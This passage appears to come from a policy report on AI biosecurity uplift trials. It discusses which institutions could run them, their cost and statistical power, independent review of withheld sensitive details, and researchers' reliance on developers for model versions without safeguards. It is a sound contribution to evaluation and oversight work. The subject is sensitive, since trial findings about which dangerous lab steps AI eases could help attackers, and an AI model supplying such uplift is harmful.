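The UK's AI Security Institute is the strongest government candidate because it has already run laboratory studies of novices, as Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports. The UK government announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Two trials a year, each costing as much as Active Site's, would take just over 2% of that sum (own calculation).

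The same announcement included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reprints the government's description of the lab as an independent non-profit that will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The description does not mention uplift trials. The lab will bring together AI researchers and biologists, so it could run such trials if the government added them to its remit, but it does not yet fill the gap. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports that the government is setting up several institutions outside its departments to study different aspects of AI, which makes a clear division of work more important.

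In the United States, Los Alamos National Laboratory has run a small pilot, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises CAISI to decide which outcomes would be worst, identify the AI abilities that could lead to them, and only then develop evaluations. This approach would favour a few demanding trials over many quick tests of minor risks.

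### Cost, secrecy and access

Active Site spent $1.9 million on a trial that could not rule out a doubling of novices' success. Ruling it out would take roughly 920 participants, which would cost about $11 million at the same cost per participant (own calculation). The real figure should be lower because most costs do not rise with the number of participants. Choosing tasks that more novices can complete would give a clearer answer for less money.

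Trials can also reveal information that helps attackers, for example by showing which steps AI makes easier. STREAM lets a developer leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, which confirms in the published report that it has seen them. Uplift trials could use the same arrangement. The public would have to trust the independent body's competence, but this is better than relying on the developer's word alone.

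Researchers will find it harder to avoid depending on developers, because they need versions of the models without safeguards, and only the developer can supply these for hosted models. The AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly as model credits and access. A company could withdraw this support after an unwelcome finding, or insist on approving publication, as OpenAI did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Contracts could guarantee researchers access for the whole trial and the right to publish their results after a review limited to dangerous details. Researchers can also study open-weight models without the developer's permission. Guerra's team found these models comparable to leading hosted ones, so a trial of one would give useful evidence that no company could block.
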